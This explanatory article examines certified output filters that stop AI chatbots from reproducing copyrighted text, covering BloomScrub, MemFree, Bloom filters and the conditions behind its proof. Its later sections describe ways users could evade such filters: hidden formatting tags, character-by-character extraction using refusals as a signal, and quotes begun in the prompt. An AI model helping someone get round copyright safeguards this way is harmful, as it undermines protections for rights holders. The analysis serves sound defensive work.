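# Certified limits on copying by AI output filters that can decline to answer: what is proved and what is not

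## What is copying risk, and what does it mean to certify a filter against it?

Copying risk is the chance that an AI system's answer reproduces text that someone else wrote and holds rights to. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text that includes copyrighted books and newspaper articles, and some prompts make them reproduce parts of it word for word. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the training data or the model. They can also leave the model as it is and add an output filter, which is software that checks each answer before the user sees it and may change or withhold it.

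Some output filters compare every answer with a list of protected works and withhold any answer that shares too long a passage with one of them. Because the refusal has no exceptions, the designers can prove a limit on what the system releases, whereas most measures against copying are supported only by test results. The limit is exact, but it covers only runs of identical characters.

### How a model comes to hold other people's sentences

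A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates training with a sentence from Jane Austen that begins "There are few people in England". Training adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes slightly more likely after "There are few", then does the same for each later word of the passage and for the rest of the training text.

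Most of what the weights encode this way is general, such as grammar, facts and the usual structure of a recipe or a contract. But the weights can also encode a specific piece of training text, which researchers call memorisation. For example, if a passage appears in the training data hundreds of times, the best prediction of what follows its opening words is the rest of the passage. Duplicates in the training data, repeated training on the same example and the number of weights all appear to influence how much a model memorises.

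Parties disagree about how common memorisation is. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that it is rare and "a bug, not a feature", and Meta cited a study in which one model's rate was about one percent. The Office answered that even one percent may not be trivial at this scale. The model in that study had trained on a collection of more than 200 million documents.

An average rate is also of little use to a particular author, because models memorise some books far more than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of each of 200 books by 14 models whose weights anyone can download. At points throughout each book, they prompted the model with 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books,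 but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the researchers got the model to output a near-perfect copy of the whole book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says that some commercial frontier systems also memorise enormous amounts of copyrighted material.

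Cooper also distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the weights, from extraction, which happens when the model outputs the memorised text. An output filter can only prevent extraction. The text stays in the weights, so a person who downloads them and runs the model without the filter can still extract it.

### Why long verbatim quotes are the clearest risk

The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

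p(passage | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a run gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90 percent, which is very high for ordinary prose, a run of 50 tokens has a probability of about 0.5 percent and a run of 100 about 0.003 percent. At 50 percent per token, a 50-token run has about one chance in 10^15. By contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that one of Meta's early models, Llama 1 30B, continued a passage of *The Great Gatsby* word for word with a probability of about 35 percent, which is too high to be due to chance.

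Short matches are weaker evidence of copying, because a competent model will often produce a common phrase without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of Wikipedia passages it had trained on and of comparable passages it had never seen, and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so about 24 percent as often for the unseen passages as for the training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was just predictable English. Researchers in this field therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of extraction.

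Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* that long verbatim excerpts create the greatest legal risk because they weaken a defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of protected work. They call such excerpts the worst case and object to judging a system by its average behaviour, because one answer that reproduces a page of a novel can lead to a lawsuit even if all the system's other answers are original.

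A filter can flag matches shorter than 37 words, or roughly 220 characters. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of 50 and 100 characters, the length of a phrase or a short sentence. Matches that short are poor evidence of memorisation, but a filter does not need to establish where a string came from. It would also flag a sentence that the user had pasted into the prompt. A false alarm leads to a rewritten sentence or a lost answer, which is much less serious than a false accusation in court.

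### The filter and its limit

An output filter of this kind checks each answer against a collection of texts called the protected list. It looks for verbatim quotes, which are unbroken runs of characters in the answer that also occur in the protected list after the software removes differences in case, spacing and punctuation. The filter must act when a quote is at least τ characters long, where τ is the length threshold.

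Suppose the list includes an invented novel with the sentence "The lamplighter climbed the harbour stairs and counted every window still alight", and that τ is 50. A user asks for a story about a port at night, and the model's draft contains that sentence. The match is 80 characters long, including spaces, so the filter may not release the draft. Instead, it has a language model reword the passage. The first rewrite only changes "climbed" to "went up". It fails too, because 57 characters still match, from the space before "the harbour" to the end of the sentence. The next rewrite is "The lamplighter went up the harbour stairs and noted each window where a lamp still burned". The longest match is now 24 characters, so the filter can release the answer.

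Rewriting may never remove every long match. Filters therefore cap the number of attempts, and if a match of 50 characters or more remains after the last one, the filter withholds the answer and returns a fixed refusal. The proof depends on this step, called abstention, because the rewriting model is itself a language model and may fail in ways nobody foresaw. BloomScrub, built by Zhang and colleagues, combines checking, rewriting and refusal in this way.

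### The certificate

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every output a system can release, given stated conditions. For the filter just described, the property is this:

> For every prompt, no answer the system can release contains a run of τ or more consecutive characters that occurs in the protected list.

Let C be the protected list and R(x) the set of answers that the system could release for prompt x. The guarantee is that, for every x and every y in R(x), no unbroken string of length τ or more in y occurs in C. Zhang and colleagues state their guarantee for quotes *longer than* τ, but their procedure also refuses at exactly τ, which gives the slightly stronger version here.

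The certificate is strong mainly because it covers every prompt and every answer. "Every prompt" includes those from people deliberately trying to extract a book, even with tricks no tester has thought of. "Every answer" accounts for the randomness of generation, since the same prompt can produce a harmless answer ninety-nine times and a copied page on the hundredth. A proof can cover all of this without a theory of how the model behaves, as long as the check misses no match and no answer can bypass it. The certificate would therefore still hold if the developer switched to a different model.

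Finding almost no copying in a test is different from certifying a limit on it. For example, OpenAI has argued in court that its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That count describes the sampled chats but sets no limit on what the next prompt could produce.

Even when the certificate holds, it covers only works on the list and applies to each answer separately. It also doesn't guarantee that the system is useful, since a system that refused every request would satisfy it.

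### Overlap, copying and infringement

The certificate covers only string overlap. It doesn't show whether someone has taken an author's expression (the particular way they put something, as opposed to the facts and ideas in it), which is what authors fear, or whether there was infringement, which is for a court to decide. People in this debate easily confuse the three.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for infringement under United States law. The material must be original expression that copyright protects. There must be copying in the legal sense, which involves access to the work and substantial similarity to its protected parts. The use must also not fall under an exception, such as fair use. A character count alone cannot establish whether any of these requirements is met.

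Overlap can occur without harming an author. Suppose a newspaper article on the protected list quotes two lines of a federal statute. If a user asks the chatbot for the statute's wording, the answer matches the article for 150 characters and triggers the filter, although the newspaper has no claim to those words. The filter treats this answer the same way it treats piracy, and it does the same when a critic quotes a sentence from a novel to discuss it, which does take the novelist's expression but may well be fair use.

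Copying without overlap is the more serious problem for anyone relying on a certificate. The lamplighter sentence that passed the filter keeps the stairs, the lit windows and the order of events from the original. One such sentence would hardly matter in court, but a whole novel reworked this way line by line might, even if no sentence in it contained a 50-character match. As Haviv and colleagues explain, a news article that mainly reports facts has thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. A novel with developed characters and a distinctive plot has thick protection, so even a heavily reworded copy may infringe. A limit on verbatim quotes therefore matches the law fairly well for news and much less well for fiction. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on news articles, where the match is better.

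They write that removing direct quotation is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for mitigating copyright risk. By Haviv and colleagues' account, "necessary" is a little strong, because many long matches are lawful. The threshold is probably better seen as a cautious rule that removes the most blatant copies, along with some text that nobody had reason to object to.

Filtering outputs also cannot settle whether the model itself infringes copyright. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model which has memorised most of a book may be, or contain, an infringing copy, whatever it outputs. Haviv and colleagues reply that extracting a text with carefully chosen prompts does not establish that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. If the courts agree with Cooper and colleagues, a developer could run a perfect filter and still face a claim over the weights.

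### Three families of guarantee

Checking outputs is one of three ways to obtain a provable guarantee in this area, and the word "guarantee" means something different in each.

- **Hard limits from checking outputs.** The system inspects each finished answer and releases only those that pass, so the limit holds for every answer, whatever the prompt.
- **Statistical bounds from calibration.** The developer uses a sample of scored answers to set the level of confidence below which the system abstains, and obtains, in the version that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, analyses, a high-probability bound on the average error among released answers, provided that future cases resemble the sample.
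- **Limits relative to a safe model.** Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a reference model that trained without the protected work, and bound the probability of a copy at 2^k times what it would be under the reference, where k is the allowed gap in bits.

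## How does a filter that rewrites or abstains work?

BloomScrub, which Zhang and colleagues built at Johns Hopkins University, checks, rewrites and refuses in a loop that starts from a finished draft:

1. Normalise the draft.
2. Look up every run of 25 consecutive characters in an index of the protected list.
3. Join neighbouring hits into quotes and measure the longest one.
4. If the longest quote is shorter than the threshold τ, release the draft.
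5. Otherwise, have a second language model rewrite the draft, and return to step 1 with the new text.
6. If a quote of τ characters or more remains when the permitted rewrites run out, discard the text and return a fixed refusal.

Only the drafting and the rewriting use a language model. The rest is ordinary string matching.

### Finding the quotes

The index can only check whether a string of exactly 25 characters (the window width, n) occurs in the protected list. The filter has to work out the length of each quote from a series of these yes-or-no results.

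Suppose the list includes an invented news article that opens "The mayor said the ferry would not sail again until divers had inspected its hull". A user asks about the ferry, and the model drafts "On Monday the mayor said the ferry would not sail again until divers had checked the rudder". The threshold is 50 characters.

After normalisation the draft is 91 characters long and contains 67 windows, each starting one character after the one before. The first window, "on monday the mayor said ", with a space at the end, isn't in the article. The eleventh, "the mayor said the ferry ", is a hit, and so are the next 38. The window after those includes the "c" of "checked", where the article has the "i" of "inspected", so it is a miss, as are all the rest.

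The filter joins the 39 hits into one quote. The first hit covers n characters and each further hit adds one more, so k consecutive hits make a quote of

n + k − 1 characters.

Here that is 25 + 39 − 1 = 63 characters, which is over the threshold. By the same formula, a forbidden quote must produce 26 hits in a row if the threshold is 50 characters, and 76 if it is 100. One index therefore works for any threshold of 25 characters or more. Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold from 50 to 250.

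The index doesn't record where a string came from, so the filter may join neighbouring hits from different works. For example, one listed article might contain the sentence "Hundreds of traders left the New York Stock Exchange in silence" and another "Snow closed the New York Stock Exchange before noon". An answer that begins "Traders left the New York Stock Exchange before noon" shares 41 characters with the first article and 40 with the second. But every window in that opening occurs in one article or the other, so the filter joins them all into a single 52-character quote and rejects the answer.

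Zhang and colleagues call these "stitched quotes" and count their detection as an advantage, because a text patched together from protected fragments may also carry legal risk. But the filter misses most patchwork, because with 25-character windows two fragments join only if they overlap in the answer by at least 24 characters. It also catches some innocent sentences built around a long name. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) warns of the same effect in a tool that traces model outputs to training data, where merging overlapping matches can create a span that never appears in full in the corpus. For a filter, this error is on the cautious side, because joining can overstate the length of a match but never understate it.

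How often ordinary text registers as a hit depends on the window width. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) counted repeated strings in a large part of the Pile, a public collection of training text. About 1.6 percent of 50-character strings also occurred elsewhere in it, compared with 7.5 percent of 25-character and 79 percent of 10-character strings. With a width of 10, nearly all ordinary English would be a hit.

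### Rewriting and refusing

The ferry draft has a 63-character quote, so the filter sends it to the rewriting model. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta, without further training. The model's prompt contains an instruction to paraphrase the draft while keeping its meaning, followed by the longest match and an instruction to rewrite that part completely. Including the match reduced the share of answers about New York Times articles that still had a quote longer than 50 characters from 16.8 percent to 10.9 percent.

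Suppose the first rewrite only replaces "said" with "stated". Both words end in "d", so the match now runs from that "d" to the space after "had". This is exactly 50 characters, or 26 hits. The filter has to act at 50 characters, so the rewrite fails by one character.

The second rewrite is "On Monday the mayor announced that divers would have to check the rudder before the ferry sailed again". The longest run it shares with the article is " the ferry ", which is 11 characters including spaces. That is shorter than a window, so there are no hits and the system releases the answer. The reader gets the same information as in the draft, in a different order.

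A simpler design would discard a failed draft and run the original model again. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) rejected this design in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* because a model that is very confident in a memorised passage will produce it again on every attempt. Rewriting avoids this problem by giving a model a different task, with the forbidden words marked.

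Rewriting can still fail. The pseudocode passes every quote found to the rewriting prompt, but Zhang and colleagues' printed template includes only the longest. An answer with several long quotes may therefore need several rounds, although the general instruction to paraphrase will often break up the other quotes too. Some quotes, such as the full name of an organisation, are also hard to reword. Zhang and colleagues allow at most five rewrites. If those fail, the system returns "Sorry, I am unable to respond."

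The published loop is slightly stricter than this description. Taken literally, it checks the draft and five rewrites, and if all six fail, it produces a sixth rewrite that it never checks. It bases the final decision on the quotes found in the fifth rewrite, so the system refuses even if the sixth would have passed. This wastes a model call and may discard a good answer, but the system returns no unchecked text. The pseudocode also marks the refusal as optional. Without it, the system would return the unchecked sixth rewrite with no certificate.

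### The Bloom filter

The index must be fast, because a 1,000-character answer requires 976 lookups and the filter repeats them after every rewrite. It must also never miss a string on the list. BloomScrub uses a Bloom filter, a data structure that Burton Bloom described in 1970.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0, together with a few hash functions. A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. To store a string, the software runs it through each hash function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To look up a string, it computes the positions again and checks whether those bits are all 1.

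For example, a filter might use a row of 20 bits and three hash functions. Storing one window sets bits 3, 8 and 17. Storing another sets bits 1 and 12, and also bit 8, which is already 1. A lookup for a third string checks bits 3, 12 and 19. Bit 19 is 0, so the string cannot have been stored, because storing it would have set that bit. A lookup for a fourth string checks bits 1, 3 and 17. All three are 1, so the result is a hit, although this string was not stored either. The first window set bits 3 and 17, and the second set bit 1.

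The filter never misses a stored string, because no operation turns a 1 back into a 0 and so the string's bits stay set. It can mistakenly flag a string that is not on the list.

An operator can add a work to a Bloom filter at any time but can't remove one by clearing its bits, because windows share bits. Clearing one window's bits might clear a bit that another window needs, and the filter would then miss a protected string. Zhang and colleagues say their method copes well with changing lists, for example after a new licensing deal. This is true for additions as long as the filter has room. If a publisher licenses its archive and the operator wants to stop blocking it, the operator has to rebuild the index from the remaining works or use a larger variant that keeps counts instead of single bits.

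### How large the index has to be

More bits per stored string mean fewer false alarms. For a false-alarm rate p, the best possible setting needs

bits per string = −ln p / (ln 2)²

A Bloom filter makes the best use of its space when half its bits are 1. Each position checked for a string outside the list then holds a 1 with probability one half, so with h hash functions the string passes all the checks with probability (1/2)^h. A false-alarm rate of 0.001 takes ten hash functions, because 2^10 is 1,024. Each stored string sets h bits, some of which other strings also set, so the row is half full when it has h / ln 2 bits per stored string, which is the formula above in another form. The lecture notes *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023) prove the result for hash functions that behave independently. They add that the rate holds only while the number of stored strings stays within the planned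 capacity. Overfilling the row causes more false alarms but still no misses.

The larger of Zhang and colleagues' two test collections had 28,000 New York Times articles. Assuming an average of 5,000 characters per article, each article contains 4,976 windows, and the collection contains about 140 million. At a false-alarm rate of p = 0.001, the formula gives 14.4 bits per window, so the index takes about 250 megabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.0001 would add 4.8 bits per window, or a little over 80 megabytes.

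At this rate, false alarms are common but nearly harmless. A 1,000-character answer will have about one, which on its own looks like a 25-character quote and is below any threshold in use. For the filter to see a 50-character quote where none exists, 26 false alarms would have to occur in a row, which has a probability of about 10^−78 if they are independent. A false alarm matters only when it falls right next to a real quote and makes it look one character longer. A genuine match of 49 characters would then count as 50 about twice in a thousand cases. Marone and Van Durme tested their own index, which used 50-character windows, on New York Times articles published after the indexed collection. They measured a false-alarm rate of 0.0007 and found no chains of consecutive hits.

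BloomScrub builds on their index software, called a Data Portrait, which they designed to let people check whether a text was in a model's training data. A plugin for the coding model StarCoder uses it to highlight code that overlaps with the training set. Their index of the Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the size of the text, while the 250-megabyte index above is almost twice the size of its text. The Pile index is smaller relative to its text because a Data Portrait by default stores only non-overlapping windows, with a new one starting every 50 characters, whereas Zhang and colleagues say they index every window.

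As it stands, a filter like BloomScrub can't store only non-overlapping windows of the protected text, which would save a lot of space, because it would underestimate the length of some matches. The stored windows start at fixed places, but a match may begin anywhere. Marone and Van Durme show that a match is certain to contain a whole stored window only if it is at least 2n − 1 characters long, where n is the window length. For 25-character windows that is 49 characters, just within a threshold of 50, so the filter would detect any match that reached the threshold. But in 14 of the 25 possible alignments, a 60-character match would contain only one complete stored window, and the filter would measure it as 25 characters and release it.

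### Replacing the Bloom filter with an exact index

Zhang and colleagues mention suffix arrays as a possible replacement for the Bloom filter in searching the protected list, but did not try them. A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search.

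This gives the length of a match directly. The software takes the answer from some point onwards and finds where that text would belong in the sorted list. One of the two entries beside that place shares the longest opening run with it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to find the longest exact matches between a model's answer and its entire training data of 4.6 trillion tokens. It needs only one search per starting point and takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens, including fetching the source documents. The underlying search engine, *Infini-gram* (2024), can count how often a phrase occurs in 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

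An exact index has no false alarms and needs no window width. Unlike a Bloom filter, it also identifies the work a quote came from, so an operator could tell a novel from a statute. Its drawback is size. According to *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a standard suffix array and its text together take up about six times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* instead uses the FM-index, a compressed relative that takes up 0.44 times the size of the text. It stores a rearranged, compressed copy of the text and only a sample of the sorted positions, and recomputes the other positions when needed.

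| Index | Size relative to the text | False alarms | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter, every 25-character window | about 1.8 | about 1 in 1,000 lookups | hashed windows |
| Bloom filter, non-overlapping 50-character windows | about 0.03 | about 1 in 1,000 lookups | hashed windows |
| Suffix array over characters | about 6 | none | the full text |
| FM-index | 0.44 | none | the full text, compressed |

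When a filter has to store every window, a Bloom filter is about four times the size of the best exact index. Its clearest advantage is speed. Ippolito and colleagues ran 10,000 Bloom filter lookups in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core, which would make a full check of a 1,000-character answer almost instant. Xu and colleagues, using FM-indexes, needed up to 0.4 seconds to count a string of ten characters or fewer, and between 8 and 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters. But their collections were as large as 17 terabytes each, and they kept the indexes on disk. An FM-index of 28,000 articles would take about 60 megabytes and fit in memory, where it would probably be fast enough.

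Switching to a token index could also invalidate a limit stated in characters. OLMoTrace and Infini-gram search for sequences of tokens, and the same characters can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a token index could miss a match that a character index would find. Xu and colleagues avoid this by indexing the raw bytes of the text.

The other argument for a Bloom filter is that it contains no readable text, so a publisher could give an AI company an index of its archive without handing over the archive. Marone and Van Durme make this case for their own design, but they add that the protection is much weaker if the index holds every window, as BloomScrub's does. Someone who knows 24 consecutive characters of an article can try each possible next character, keep the one that produces a hit, and repeat until the end of the article. After normalisation there are only about 37 characters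 to try (letters, digits and the space).

### Blocking tokens while the model writes

MemFree decoding, an older method that Ippolito and colleagues published in 2022, prevents long matches as the model writes, so nothing needs repair afterwards. It also uses a Bloom filter, but one that stores runs of tokens, called n-grams. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether that token would complete a listed n-gram. If so, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model takes the next best one. The software only needs to check the n-gram that ends in the new token, because it checked the others at earlier steps.

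Their experiments used runs of ten tokens. To save space, they stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, reasoning that models mostly memorise repeated text. This shrank the index from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 but left it incomplete. The largest model they tested reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter and four with it. All four were too rare to be in the index.

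The weakness of MemFree is that it changes very little. Suppose a model has memorised the ferry article and begins to recite it, the software blocks runs of six tokens, and every word is one token. The first five words pass. The sixth, "would", would complete a listed run, so the model writes "could" instead. Every run that includes "could" is new, so the model can go on reciting until it has written five original words after it. At that point the software blocks "had" and the model writes "have":

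> The mayor said the ferry could not sail again until divers have inspected its hull.

Thirteen of the fifteen words come from the newspaper, in the same order, and the tenses no longer agree. The software can't recast the sentence because the earlier words are already fixed by the time it blocks one. In Ippolito and colleagues' tests, most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes.

BloomScrub would release this sentence if a model drafted it, since the longest match is only 35 characters. The two methods differ mainly in what happens when a text fails. MemFree swaps a single token, while BloomScrub has a model rewrite the whole text, which usually moves it much further from the original than the rule requires. Zhang and colleagues measured this by counting the character edits between each method's outputs and the real articles. MemFree increased that distance only slightly compared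 with an unprotected model, and BloomScrub increased it considerably more.

They also give an example of the damage MemFree can do, a sentence saying that a hurricane "is forecast" to approach Bermuda, with an extra space after "forecast". They count the missing "-ed" as an error too, although "is forecast" is standard English. The extra space matters more because it makes the token sequence new, so the text passes MemFree, but the space disappears when software normalises the text. This probably helps explain why Zhang and colleagues still found quotes longer than 50 characters in a third of MemFree's answers about New York Times articles.

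MemFree also has to change the model's token probabilities at every step, so only someone who controls how the model generates text can use it. BloomScrub needs only the finished draft, so a company can run it on answers from another developer's model and use a different model for the rewriting. Users wait longer with BloomScrub because it has to hold back the whole answer until the answer passes, and every rewrite takes about as long as writing a new answer. A system with MemFree can display each word as the model produces it.

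## Why does the guarantee hold, and on what conditions?

The guarantee rests on a short counting argument, which Zhang and colleagues give in a two-sentence footnote. The argument is sound, but it depends on several assumptions, including that the index is complete and that users see only output the filter has checked. A filter in actual use is more likely to fail because one of these assumptions is false than because of an error in the mathematics.

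### The proof

Let n be the window width and τ the length threshold, with τ at least n. Take any normalised answer that contains a verbatim quote of L characters, where L is at least τ.

1. The quote contains L − n + 1 windows, each starting one character after the one before.
2. The quote occurs unbroken in a protected work, so each of these windows is also a window of that work, and the index holds it.
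3. A Bloom filter never misses a stored string, so every one of these lookups is a hit.
4. The hits are consecutive, so the filter joins them. A run of k hits measures n + k − 1 characters, which here comes to n + (L − n + 1) − 1 = L. Further hits on either side can make the span longer but not shorter.
5. The longest span in the answer is therefore at least L, and so at least τ, and the filter does not release the answer.

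An answer that the filter does release therefore contains no quote of τ characters or more.

No step depends on the prompt or on the model that wrote the answer, so the certificate covers hostile users and untested models. It also holds if the rewriting model produces a bad rewrite. For example, if a draft contained an instruction to restore the original wording and the rewriting model followed it, the next check would reject the result.

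Zhang and colleagues made their test harder by first training the drafting model further on the protected articles. Without protection, 62.5 percent of its answers about New York Times articles contained a quote longer than 50 characters. With the full procedure, including refusal, the rate was 0.0 percent. The proof already implies that figure, so the test mainly checks the code. They measured the rate with a separate index of 50-character windows, which could reveal a bug in the filter but not a work missing from both indexes.

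The proof needs seven conditions:

- The threshold τ is at least the window width n.
- The protected list includes the work in the edition that the answer quotes, and the index stores every window of it.
- The software normalises the list and the answers in the same way.
- Nobody deletes a window that a listed work still needs.
- The text that passes the check is the text that the user receives.
- Everything the user receives passes the check, including files, the results of tool calls and retrieved pages.
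- The refusal message contains no long quote.

### Gaps in the index

A filter can't enforce a limit shorter than its windows. If an operator set a limit of 40 characters on an index with 50-character windows, like those of Marone and Van Durme, a 45-character quote would contain no complete window, so it would produce no hits.

Small differences between editions can also hide a quote from the filter. Suppose the list includes only the American edition of the lamplighter novel, which prints "harbor", and the model recites the British sentence "The lamplighter climbed the harbour stairs and counted every window still alight". The extra "u" splits the 80-character sentence into matches of 33 and 46 characters, so the filter releases it. If the model continued into the next sentence, the second match would soon reach 50 characters and the filter would reject the answer. But if the operator built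 the list from a poor scan, with a misread letter every few words, the filter could miss the whole book. For news, the problem is more often timing. A chatbot with a search tool can quote an article minutes after publication, perhaps before the operator has added it to the list.

Mismatched normalisation has the same effect as a bad scan. Marone and Van Durme's published software normalises only spacing, while BloomScrub also removes differences in case and punctuation. If an operator built the index with the first method and checked outputs with the second, the checker would miss every window that had a capital letter or a comma in the original. One mismatched character makes the checker miss all 25 windows that contain it, and one every 50 characters keeps every match below a threshold of 50. Accents can cause this too, because software can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed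 by a separate accent.

The certified limit applies to the number of characters after normalisation, so a passage of 50 printed characters that includes one comma counts as 49, and the filter may release it. The difference is small for ordinary prose but would be larger for computer code, which is full of punctuation.

Deletion is a risk only in indexes that support it, such as the cuckoo filter, which stores a short fingerprint of each string. A standard Bloom filter doesn't support deletion. *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (2022) warns that deleting a string that was never in a cuckoo filter can make the filter miss one that was, because the two may share a fingerprint. Licensing could cause a similar fault if a publisher licenses its archive and the operator deletes that archive's windows, because some of them may also occur in another publisher's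 articles. The deletion is safe only if the index keeps a separate record for each publisher or a count of how often each window occurs.

A single missing window can break the guarantee. The 63-character quote from the ferry article produces 39 consecutive hits. If the 20th window is missing from the index, two runs of 19 hits remain. The filter measures each as 43 characters and releases the answer. In general, each run can have up to τ − n hits without reaching the threshold, so one missing window can let through a quote of up to 2τ − n characters. For a threshold of 50 and windows of 25, that is 75 characters.

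An operator can catch most of these faults by running every listed work through the filter as if it were an answer, and repeating the test after each change to the index. The filter should report each work as one unbroken quote. This test would reveal a mismatch in normalisation or a wrongly deleted window, but not a missing edition.

### Text that bypasses the check

Once an answer has passed, the system can safely shorten it, because cutting text never creates a longer quote. Any other change needs a new check. Joining two passed texts can complete a quote that neither contains alone, and a spelling corrector can complete one that only a misspelt word had interrupted.

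A user could evade the filter by asking the model to put an empty pair of bold tags inside a word every few words. The tags display nothing on a web page, but their letters interrupt the match, so the filter checks "maybbor" while the reader sees "mayor". To prevent this, the filter has to check the text as it will appear on screen.

Many systems also deliver text outside the chat answer. A model may write a file, send an email through a tool or run a program that prints a result, and the interface may show extracts from web pages. A filter that checks only the chat answer misses all of this text. The filter must check the decoded contents of files, because string matching can't find copied text in a compressed document. The system must also refuse whenever a check fails to finish. If it releases unchecked drafts while the index is offline, nothing limits what it can copy during that time.

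BloomScrub's refusal has only 28 characters after normalisation, so it can't break a limit of 50, whatever is on the list. A more helpful refusal that named the article it was declining to quote could break the limit, because a headline of 50 characters or more would itself be a forbidden quote.

Even a fixed refusal reveals that the draft matched something on the list. Someone who knows 49 consecutive characters of an article could ask the model to repeat them with one more character added, trying each possible character in turn. When the filter rewords or refuses an attempt, the user learns that its added character is the next one in the article. This takes at most 37 requests per character, so a patient user could recover the article without ever receiving a forbidden quote. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it covers each answer separately.

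### Streaming

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing text while the model is still writing. A filter can't withhold text that is already on the screen, so a hard limit requires a buffer that holds back each piece of text until it passes the check.

Commercial services offer streaming with and without such a buffer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both modes for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. By default, Bedrock's filters scan each chunk of text before the user receives it. In the asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk immediately, and the filters block later chunks if they find a problem.

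Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. With the asynchronous filter, a warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text, twenty times a limit of 50. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service streams the answer word by word before flagging a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters as protected material. Microsoft advises developers to remove flagged text from the screen, but by then the user may have read it and a program may have saved it. Microsoft also warns that text flagged this late might not be eligible for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims.

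The proof applies if, before releasing each new chunk, the filter checks it together with the last τ − 1 characters already released. Any run of τ characters that ends in the new chunk then lies entirely within the checked text. If the filter checked each chunk on its own, with τ = 50, a 98-character quote could pass as 49 characters at the end of one chunk and 49 at the start of the next. With chunks shorter than 50 characters, it would never find a forbidden quote.

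NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia for adding checks to chatbots, has a setting for this overlap. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, it checks text in chunks of 200 tokens by default and carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk. Those 50 tokens are roughly 220 characters of ordinary English, more than enough for a limit of 50 or 100 characters. But by default, the toolkit also sends each chunk to the user before checking it, so an operator who wants a hard limit has to change that setting.

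The overlap lets a filter stop a forbidden quote, but the user may already have seen its first 49 characters. If the system also holds back the latest 49 characters, a delay of only about eight words, the whole match is still in the buffer when its 50th character arrives, and a model can reword it. If rewording fails, the system can stop there, since the text already on the screen is within the limit. A streaming version of BloomScrub could keep the certificate, but it could reword only the text still in the buffer, so its answers would probably stay closer to the original.

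### Quotes that begin in the prompt

The filter checks only the answer, so it doesn't count the part of a quote that the user supplied. Suppose a user types "Complete this: the mayor said the ferry would not sail again until" and the model answers "divers had inspected its hull", which completes a sentence from a newspaper article. The answer matches the article for 29 characters and passes. The screen now shows the whole 81-character sentence, of which 52 characters came from the user.

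Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on prompts much like this one. They gave the model the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its answer with the next 200. Their measured rates also include only the quotes within the answer.

This seems reasonable, since the user already had the first part and the system supplied only 29 characters. By contrast, MemFree, the older method that blocks tokens while the model writes, checks each new token together with the text before it, including the prompt, as Ippolito and colleagues describe it. It can therefore block a run of tokens that began in the prompt. BloomScrub could do something similar by checking each answer together with the last τ − 1 characters of the prompt. In a chat, though, the user could paste the passage and then write "please continue", which would separate the passage from the answer and break the match.

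### The unchecked last rewrite

BloomScrub's published loop doesn't check the last rewrite it makes before refusing to answer, but this doesn't affect the proof. The system returns a text only if it has just checked it and found no quote of τ characters or more. If the last check finds such a quote, the system rewrites the text once more but returns a refusal instead of the rewrite. Checking this rewrite too would take a fraction of a second and let the system release it if it passed, without weakening the certificate.

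The proof fails if an operator turns off the optional refusal. Without it, Zhang and colleagues found quotes longer than 50 characters in 5.6 percent of answers about CNN and Daily Mail articles, and in about twice that share of answers about New York Times articles. They call both versions BloomScrub, but the certificate covers only the version that can refuse.

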